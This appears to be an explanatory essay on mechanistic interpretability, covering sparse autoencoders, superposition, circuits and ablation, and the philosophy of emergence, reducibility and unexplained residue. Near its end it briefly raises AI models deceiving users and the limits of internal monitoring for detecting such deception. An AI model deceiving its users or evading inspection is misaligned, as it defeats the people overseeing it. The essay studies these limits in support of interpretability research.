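# Emergence, reducibility and unexplained residue in reverse-engineered neural networks

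## How a trained network is taken apart, and what can be left over

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. To explain what a network does, researchers divide it into components, work out what each one does, and check whether together they produce the network's behaviour. Every method so far has left a residue, which is some part of the network's activity, computation or behaviour that the explanation does not account for. Some researchers attribute the residue to immature tools, while others suspect that networks have properties that no manageable set of components can explain.

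### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, changes negative numbers to zero and leaves others unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, vary with the input. A layer's activations form a vector, which can be seen as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.

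Most large language models are transformers, networks that take in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a probability. Each token first becomes a vector, which passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which bring in information from earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which could mean a financial institution until "mud" and "fish" nearby point to a river. The feed-forward layer consists of ordinary neurons and works on each token's vector separately.

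Neither kind of layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts in one line, leaving out some normalisation:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after block $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention layer's contribution and $f_i^{l}$ is the feed-forward layer's. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream (the name has nothing to do with unexplained residue). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added since. It does no processing of its own, and it is the only way the layers can pass information to one another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*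 (2026) states the same property as a formal proposition about standard transformers.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the neurons it connects. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

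Developers choose a network's architecture, its training data and a measure of error, but they don't write the calculation that the trained network performs. For language models, the measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A network that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to lower this loss. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do.

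Anyone who has a network's weights can read every one of them and rerun any step of the calculation, but the weights are billions of numbers with no labels to show what they are for. Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison makes the task sound somewhat easier than it is, because a compiled program, unlike a network, usually had source code to begin with.

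### Features and the directions that represent them

Neurons look like the obvious components of a network, and explaining the network would be fairly easy if each one responded to a single recognisable thing. Some do, such as the neurons in vision models that respond to curves, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

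Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". The word has never had a settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three working definitions and warned against committing to one too early. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, and deliberately do not require that a human recognise them.

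Most work also assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of property $j$ in that input, and $w_j$ is the fixed direction belonging to the property. In its weak version the hypothesis covers some features, in its strong version all of them. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for the weak version and counterexamples to the strong one in some models.

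A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature makes the features that overlap with it look slightly active too.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case of superposition. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Applying a ReLU to $h$ recovers the first feature, and applying it to $-h$ recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to give $h = 0$ and the decoder recovers neither. If each feature is independently present on one input in a hundred, both are present on one input in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear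 decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rare and the network can decode them nonlinearly.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features at right angles, with both directions turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues gave another example, in which training favours a polysemantic neuron without superposition because it lowers the loss. Imagine one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, two tokens are equally likely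 whether it is on or off, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that may yet prove false.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. That set is its dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form:

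$$\text{hidden}(x) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\text{Sae}(x) = W_{dec}\,\text{hidden}(x) + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \text{Sae}(x)\rVert_2^2 + S\big(\text{hidden}(x)\big)$$

The first line, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each direction in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ helps make most of them zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) by its number and adds everything up. The $b$ terms are learned constants. Training minimises the third line, which is the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a term $S$ that grows as more directions come into use. Some versions penalise the sum of the encoder's numbers, and others penalise how many are above zero. A third kind has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest. Bricken and colleagues applied the method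 to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions.

A small example shows where the error comes from. Take an activation vector $x = (3.8,\ 3.4,\ 2)$, set the constants to zero, and suppose the dictionary holds five directions, among them $d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, $d_2 = (0,\ 0,\ 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0)$. The encoder gives $d_1$ the value 5, $d_2$ the value 2 and the rest zero, so the decoder returns

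$$5\,d_1 + 2\,d_2 = (3,\ 4,\ 2)$$

and leaves the error vector $x - \text{Sae}(x) = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0)$, whose squared length is 1. The dictionary does contain a direction that would remove this error, namely $d_3$. But let the sparsity term be 1.5 for each active direction. With two directions the total loss is 1 + 3 = 4. With three it is 0 + 4.5, so the version with the error scores better. An SAE can leave an error because its dictionary lacks a direction, and it can also leave one because using the direction costs more than it saves.

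Researchers judge an SAE over many inputs by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average activation gives an FVU of 1. In the example, the squared error is 1/30 of the vector's squared length. If that proportion held for every input and the activations averaged zero, the FVU would be about 0.033.

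Training the sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses neither human concepts nor the network's final output. After training, people interpret each direction by looking at which inputs activate it and what changes when they alter it.

### Circuits and ablation

Directions and neurons describe what a network represents at one place. To explain how the network carries out a task, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of its components and connections said to perform that task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph.

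The usual test is ablation, removing or overwriting a component to see how the output changes. The experimenter can set the component's activation to zero, replace it with its average, or paste in its value from another input. Sharkey and colleagues describe pasting activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the component carried information about the country. This test would miss a component that only carried the information that the answer is a city, because that is true of both prompts. Overwriting can also push a network into states that never arise in ordinary use, so the results may be misleading.

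Researchers often measure the change as a rise in cross-entropy loss, which depends on how well the network predicts the text. An alternative is the KL divergence, which compares the altered network's predictions with the original's. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the original and altered networks give to each possible next token, and averages it using the original's probabilities as weights. It is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical. The two measures can disagree because an altered network may predict the text about as well as before while making different mistakes.

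### Where residue appears

Sharkey and colleagues split reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing its components, and validating the descriptions. Something can be lost at each step, so residue takes three forms.

One kind of residue is the part of the activations that the components do not reconstruct. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), this is the error vector, and its size is measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Engels and colleagues found a good deal of structure in this error, so it need not be random noise.

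Another is behaviour that the chosen components do not reproduce. Researchers measure it by running the network with rebuilt activations in place of the real ones, or with everything outside a proposed circuit ablated. Bricken and colleagues did the former with a dictionary of 4,096 directions. This did 21% as much damage as setting the whole layer to zero, which they reported as 79% of the layer's contribution recovered. This figure cannot be converted into an FVU, because the effect of an error depends on the weights in later layers. In the example above, a neuron in the next layer with weights $(0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0)$ would compute 1 from the real vector and 0 from the rebuilt one, even though the error is one thirtieth of the squared length. A neuron with weights $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ would compute the same value from both.

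The third kind of residue is components that researchers have found but cannot describe. Bricken and colleagues warned that some of their features were not cleanly interpretable, including some that counted towards the 79%. Shrinking the other two kinds of residue can make this one worse. As Sharkey and colleagues note, a dictionary that can grow without limit ends up with one direction for each data point. It would reconstruct everything without explaining any of it. What a network represents may also not match any concept people already have.

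There are two opposing views of what this residue means, and a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.1 is compatible with both. *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note by Chris Olah, a co-author of several of the works above, describes superposition as the obstacle to understanding networks from the bottom up. Olah also worried that there may be too many features to understand even after researchers have separated them, and hoped that features would fall into families that people could grasp as a whole. On this view, the residue consists of more features, which better tools will find and organise. The opposing view is that part of the residue is not made of separable features at all, or that a complete list of components would be too long to count as an explanation.

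## What emergence and reducibility mean

People who doubt that better tools will remove the residue often say that a network's behaviour is emergent, or irreducible to the network's parts. Both words have several senses, and a system can be irreducible in one sense even though people understand it completely.

In the broadest sense, which McKenzie (2025) gives in *Emergence*, a property is emergent if a whole has it and the individual parts do not. A piece of gold, for example, is shiny even though a single gold atom is not. By this standard, everything interesting about a language model is emergent, since no single weight can translate French. But the standard also applies to nearly everything else. Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence* that file cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties.

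In discussions of language models, "emergent abilities" are skills that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly as models grow. This sense compares different models, whereas the senses discussed below concern how one system relates to its own parts. A sudden jump need not involve an unusual mechanism. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right, and gets each one right independently with probability $p$. As $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 0.99, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.6% to 35% to 90%. A skill can appear suddenly or gradually whether its mechanism is simple or very complicated.

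### Strong emergence

Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. The philosopher C. D. Broad proposed a similar test in 1925, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes. In Broad's version, nobody could deduce the properties of the whole even from complete knowledge of the parts, alone or in other combinations. Such phenomena would need fundamental laws of their own. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case.

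A network's behaviour is not strongly emergent. The weights and the input fix the output, and running the network amounts to deducing that output step by step. When a language model picks its next token at random, the weights and the input still fix the probabilities. The behaviour is not emergent by Broad's test either, because a neuron does the same arithmetic inside the network as it would alone. If a network were conscious, and Chalmers is right about consciousness, its experience would be strongly emergent, but its outputs would still follow from its weights.

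Someone could deduce a network's outputs without understanding them, so the question is whether a set of parts small and simple enough for people to work with explains what the network does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term Principle of Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle unseen inputs. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless this conjecture holds.

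### Weak emergence and computational irreducibility

Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level, even if it can be deduced from them. Whether something is unexpected depends on the observer, and Chalmers accepts that weak emergence is partly a psychological property.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) replaced surprise with a formal condition as the test for emergence. The condition applies to systems whose parts change step by step according to a fixed rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting arrangement, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly. If a shorter derivation exists, the state is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found that derivation. Deriving a weakly emergent state therefore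 requires simulation no matter how fast one can calculate.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run the game. After 1,103 steps the pattern settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

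In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram (2002) defined a closely related property, computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. Wolfram argued that such processes exist by considering universal systems, which can emulate any other system. If a predictor could always outrun a universal system, the universal system could emulate that predictor and so outrun itself, which is impossible.

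Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that irreducibility rules out much less than it seems to. On one reading, it comes down to the halting problem, the proof that no single procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Many procedures could still each work for a broad class of programs. On other readings, irreducibility rules out only predictions that are perfectly exact or reach indefinitely far ahead. Tabatabaei Ghomi also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life and found that merging neighbouring cells into larger ones can make an irreducible rule reducible, though the merged version loses some detail. A system with no exact explanation may therefore still have an approximate one.

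An inefficient description can also make a reducible process look irreducible. In another of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples, every bacterium in a colony divides once per generation. Starting from one bacterium and adding one for each division takes $2^n - 1$ additions to reach generation $n$, or 1,048,575 for 20 generations. Doubling the total each generation takes 20 steps.

Irreducibility in Wolfram's sense is not the main obstacle to understanding neural networks, since one pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers and a computer finishes it quickly. It is also possible to understand a process and still have to go through every step, as someone who understands long division still has to work through the digits. Bedau's later version of the idea, in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), is more relevant to the residue. In this version, weak emergence means that the lower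 level explains the higher one, but only in an especially complicated way that nobody can compress. A network's residue would be weakly emergent in this sense if no explanation of it were much shorter than the calculation itself.

### Reduction to laws and reduction to mechanisms

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) fully accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that people could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it. Large collections of particles behave in new ways, and understanding them takes new concepts at each level. Anderson still thought that taking a system apart could be fruitful, even where building it up from first principles was all but impossible. Researchers who reverse-engineer a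 network take apart a finished system.

According to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, to reduce one theory to another is to derive its laws. The lower-level theory rarely contains the higher-level theory's terms, so the derivation also needs bridge laws that connect the two vocabularies. Gas temperature is the textbook case. A molecule of mass $m$ bouncing between two walls a distance $L$ apart, at speed $v_x$, hits a given wall once every $2L/v_x$ seconds and passes on momentum $2mv_x$ each time. Its average force on the wall is therefore $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up $N$ molecules that move equally in all three directions gives the pressure $p$ in a volume $V$:

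$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3}\,N\,\big\langle \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over molecules. The known law for thin gases is $pV = NkT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. Mechanics has no term for temperature, so the first equation yields the second only with the bridge law

$$\big\langle \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \big\rangle = \tfrac{3}{2}\,kT$$

Few other sciences have reductions as neat as this. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that many different physical arrangements can realise the same higher-level property, so no single bridge law will connect that property to the physical level. Two networks with quite different weights might both add numbers. A derivation can also fail to explain its result. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) repeats a well-known example of this. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce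 a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the shadow's length from the height, but only the second deduction explains its result.

Mechanistic reduction does not need general laws. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson divide it into decomposition, which separates what a system does into simpler operations, and localisation, which assigns each operation to a part that carries it out. Posner and colleagues describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. A circuit in a neural network is meant to be an explanation of this kind. It can explain one network without explaining others that do the same task. The explanation becomes difficult when operations do not correspond to separate parts, as with a polysemantic neuron, but researchers can sometimes fix this by dividing the network differently.

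### Aggregates and nearly decomposable systems

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, treats emergence as compatible with reduction. A property of a system is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and it is a mere aggregate if it does not. An aggregate property satisfies four conditions:

- swapping parts for one another, or for similar parts, leaves it unchanged;
- adding or removing parts does not change its character;
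- taking the system apart and regrouping the parts leaves it unchanged;
- the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions to a very good approximation. *Emergence Made Ontological?* objects that almost no other property does, so nearly every property would count as emergent. The conditions are more useful when treated as a matter of degree. A system may come closer to meeting them under one division into parts than under another, which is a reason to prefer the first division. In a transformer, the layers' contributions to the residual stream can be added in any order and give the same total. But removing one layer changes what later layers compute, so the transformer as a whole is far from an aggregate.

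Most systems that people manage to explain lie somewhere between an aggregate and a tangle. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. Simon's example is a building in which well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and write down how quickly heat flows between each pair of cubicles, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference:

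$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large numbers all lie in two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. With these values, a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves in about 21 minutes, while a difference between the rooms takes about 69 hours to halve. The rooms therefore behave almost independently over a short time. Over a long time they affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

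Very few conceivable systems have this property, but Simon thought that many natural and social ones do. Strongly interacting parts can be far apart, linked by nerve cells or telephone wires. Not every part has to belong to a neat group. Simon made an exception for consumers in an economy, who have strong links to most industries. The residual stream is similar because every layer uses it. Simon concluded that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist", meaning that someone can believe that the parts and their interactions determine everything and still find it hard to work out the behaviour of the whole.

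### Temperature, gliders and exclusive-or

Simple cases show how much these senses differ. The glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. Exclusive-or is a function of two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Sense of "emergent" | Temperature of a thin gas | A lone glider | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts lack the property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
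| Not deducible even in principle | No | No | No |
| Unexpected | Depends on the observer | Yes | No |
| Derivable only by simulation | No | No | No |
| Depends on how the parts are organised | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

A single molecule has no temperature, but the temperature of a thin gas is close to an aggregate. If the molecules are divided at random into two large groups, both groups have almost the same average energy.

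Chalmers's and Bedau's definitions of weak emergence classify the glider differently. A glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Chalmers counts gliders as weakly emergent because nobody would expect them from the rule. A lone glider is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because anyone who has watched four steps can work out, without simulating the rest, that it will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps. Finding out whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider usually does require simulation. Even then, Bedau points out that one can run many random patterns, count how often gliders appear and state the result as a simple statistical law.

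Exclusive-or depends entirely on interaction, which one can show in bits. Let the inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output $Y$ is then also equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning that the first input is 1 leaves the output just as uncertain as before, and so does learning that it is 0. The same goes for the second input. Learning both settles the matter. Writing $I$ for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another,

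$$I(X_1;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 1$$

Yet nothing about exclusive-or is mysterious. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute it:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The neuron $h_1$ counts how many inputs are 1. The neuron $h_2$ is active only when both inputs are 1, and the output is then the count minus 2, which is 0. This explanation also predicts that ablating $h_2$ (setting it to zero) changes the output only when both inputs are 1, from 0 to 2.

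An explanation by parts can succeed even when a system's behaviour depends wholly on how its parts interact, as long as the explanation includes the interactions. An explanation that only adds up what each part does alone will fail. Having many interacting parts does not by itself make a system hard to explain. For example, consider a function of 1,000 random bits that gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any 999 of the bits carry no information about the output, but the rule fits in one sentence. A network with thousands of irregular interactions would be harder to explain, because the explanation would have to describe each of them.

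### Measuring what a higher level adds

Some researchers have tried to measure when a description in terms of larger units is more informative than one in terms of the parts. Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence uses effective information, which is calculated by setting a system to each of its possible states equally often and measuring how many bits of information the chosen state gives about the next one. If grouping the states raises this number, the higher level is causally emergent.

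An example is a system with eight states, where the first seven all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. If all eight are equally likely, the next state is state 1 seven times out of eight, and the effective information is about 0.54 bits. If we group the first seven states as A and call state 8 B, then A always leads to A and B to B. With A and B equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit, so the higher level seems to have more causal power than the lower one.

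The main objection is that the gain comes from changing the experiment. Making A and B equally likely means choosing state 8 half the time instead of one time in eight. If state 8 is also chosen half the time in the original system, the next state is equally likely to be state 1 or state 8, and the lower level also carries 1 bit. When both levels use the same probabilities, grouping states cannot add information. Grouping may still give a shorter and more useful description, but effective information does not measure that directly.

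Partial information decomposition takes a different approach and asks how several parts share the information they carry. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, give the formula for two sources:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

The redundant information, Red, is available from either source alone. Each unique term, Un, is the information available from only one of the sources, and the synergy, Syn, is the information available only from both together. For exclusive-or, the synergy is 1 bit and the other terms are zero.

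A second measure that goes by the name of causal emergence builds on this decomposition. It takes the information that a large-scale feature $V$ carries about its own future and subtracts what each part $X^i$ carries about that future:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t'}) - \sum_i I(X^i_t;V_{t'})$$

A positive $\Psi$ shows emergence, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the sum over parts counts shared information more than once. Suppose ten parts each store a copy of the same random bit and a private random bit. Let $V$ consist of the shared bit and the parity of the private bits (whether their sum is odd or even), and let $V$ stay constant over time. $V$ carries 2 bits about its future. Each part carries 1 bit about that future, the shared one, so $\Psi = 2 - 10 = -8$, even though no single part gives any information about the parity. Sas and colleagues correct for this by adding back the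 repeated counts, here 9 bits, which gives a corrected value of 1.

The correction requires a formula for redundancy, and researchers have proposed many. Sas and colleagues report that the formulas tend to give qualitatively similar results, but warn that information measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. The result also depends on which parts are chosen. In the exclusive-or network above, the output is 1 exactly when $h_1$ is 1, so that neuron alone carries the full bit. The same function therefore has 1 bit of synergy between its inputs and none between its two neurons.

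## The argument that networks cannot be explained by their parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that researchers should not expect to reduce them to simple mechanisms. An earlier forum essay, *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), reaches a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility. Neither essay numbers its premises, but the argument they broadly share has four:

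1. The behaviour that matters depends on very many weak interactions between components.
2. No set of components small enough for people to grasp reproduces that behaviour.
3. What such a set leaves out matters, above all in rare cases.
4. Better methods will not shrink the residue enough to change this.

The conclusion is that researchers should study higher-level patterns instead. Measurements could count for or against each premise:

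| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Many weak interactions | Thousands of components each contribute a little, and none stands out | A few components account for most of the effect |
| 2. No graspable set | Adding components keeps improving the match, up to numbers nobody could follow | A small set reproduces the behaviour, even on inputs that played no part in finding it |
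| 3. The residue matters | Unusual outputs and failures depend on what the explanation omits | Removing the residue changes nothing important, even on rare inputs |
| 4. Better methods will not help enough | The residue levels off, or shrinks very slowly, as methods improve | The residue approaches zero while people can still describe the components |

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the opposite view, that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, as the guiding belief of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this view, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott fairly call it an assumption that such understandable processes exist, but their second premise is equally unproven.

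### The version based on irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability* applies computational irreducibility to an AI agent and its environment rather than to a single pass through a network, because each action changes what the agent encounters next. If that combined system is irreducible, the most efficient way to predict the agent's behavior is to run it in that exact environment, and data about its internals can't make the prediction more efficient.

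This argument concerns prediction more than explanation. The essay relies on a paper about ecosystems by Beckage and colleagues, who add that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight even when they could not have predicted it. Commenters also doubted that irreducibility rules out the predictions people need. Erik pointed out that nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Beth objected that people predict one another quite well from goals and habits. The essay's author agreed with Beth and narrowed the main point to the claim that an agent's intentions are hard to identify from its internals, and that predictions based on those intentions may fail in unfamiliar environments. This narrower claim may be true, but it is much weaker than the second premise.

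### How widely the effects are spread

Hendrycks and Hiscott, who do not rely on irreducibility, define complex systems by the countless weak, nonlinear connections between their huge numbers of components. They count today's AI models among these systems.

Whether a small set of components can explain a behaviour depends on how unequal their contributions are. Suppose 1,000 components contribute to a behaviour and their contributions simply add up. If all contribute equally, the top 20 account for 2% of the total. If each contributes 80% as much as the one before, the top 20 account for 99%. In an intermediate case, the second component contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The top 20 then account for 48%, and reaching 90% takes 473 components. An explanation with 20 components would be partly right but would miss about half of the effect. If the components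 also interact, there are 499,500 pairs to consider.

Some network behaviours can be explained by the network's parts. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how Olah's team explained the curve detectors in the vision model InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, and those combine into curves. The team checked this explanation by setting the weights of a replica by hand, and the replica responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook use the case to answer the objection that networks are too complex to explain this way. They argue that many parameters can implement only a few mechanisms, because the same pattern recurs across whole families of neurons, and that an explanation need not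 describe individual parameters.

But curve detection is a narrow task in a vision model. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did less well, so others must have been involved too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that the strongest successes are in well-defined behaviours, and that there is a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in the most capable systems. The first two premises are therefore false for some behaviours and unsettled for those critics care about most.

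*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes something like the intermediate case. In the team's view, networks have some legible structure containing the key factors behind their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They think interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure and has made little progress on the tail.

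### Rare inputs and rare mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the danger lies in rare cases. A compressed explanation keeps the core features and drops the exceptions, but much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. If a model does something dangerous on one input in 10,000, an explanation that misses every such case can still have an average accuracy of 99.99%.

They also cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a convincing pattern. In another dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated the same neuron did not fit that pattern. An explanation that researchers have tested too narrowly can therefore fail on ordinary text as well as in exotic cases.

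However, a rare input does not always involve a rare mechanism. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook note that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. Researchers then found prominent neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain. The third premise is more convincing for mechanisms that are almost never active, such as the very rare features that Olah fears may be impossible to extract.

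The argument is also more convincing when someone wants a guarantee about a model's behavior. To show that a model will never deceive its users, researchers would have to show that nothing in the unexplained residue could produce deception. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding networks that completely, though he does not expect any other method to provide such a guarantee either. Researchers can find out why a model made a particular mistake with a much less complete understanding.

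### Whether the obstacles are technical

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the fourth premise mainly with the field's track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed in a 2020 study when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. But saliency maps never divided a network into interacting components, so their failure is weak evidence about methods that do. We would also expect a run of disappointing methods if the tools were merely immature.

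In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's head, Amodei, gives superposition as an example of an obstacle that turned out to be technical. It held up work on language models until researchers found that sparse autoencoders could separate many of the overlapping features. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Olah also considers superposition the main obstacle.

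Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, a kind of "MRI for AI". Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that a real MRI scan shows which brain areas are active but does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron. Similarly, interpretability could diagnose problems reliably and still leave a large unexplained residue, so Amodei winning the bet would not refute the fourth premise.

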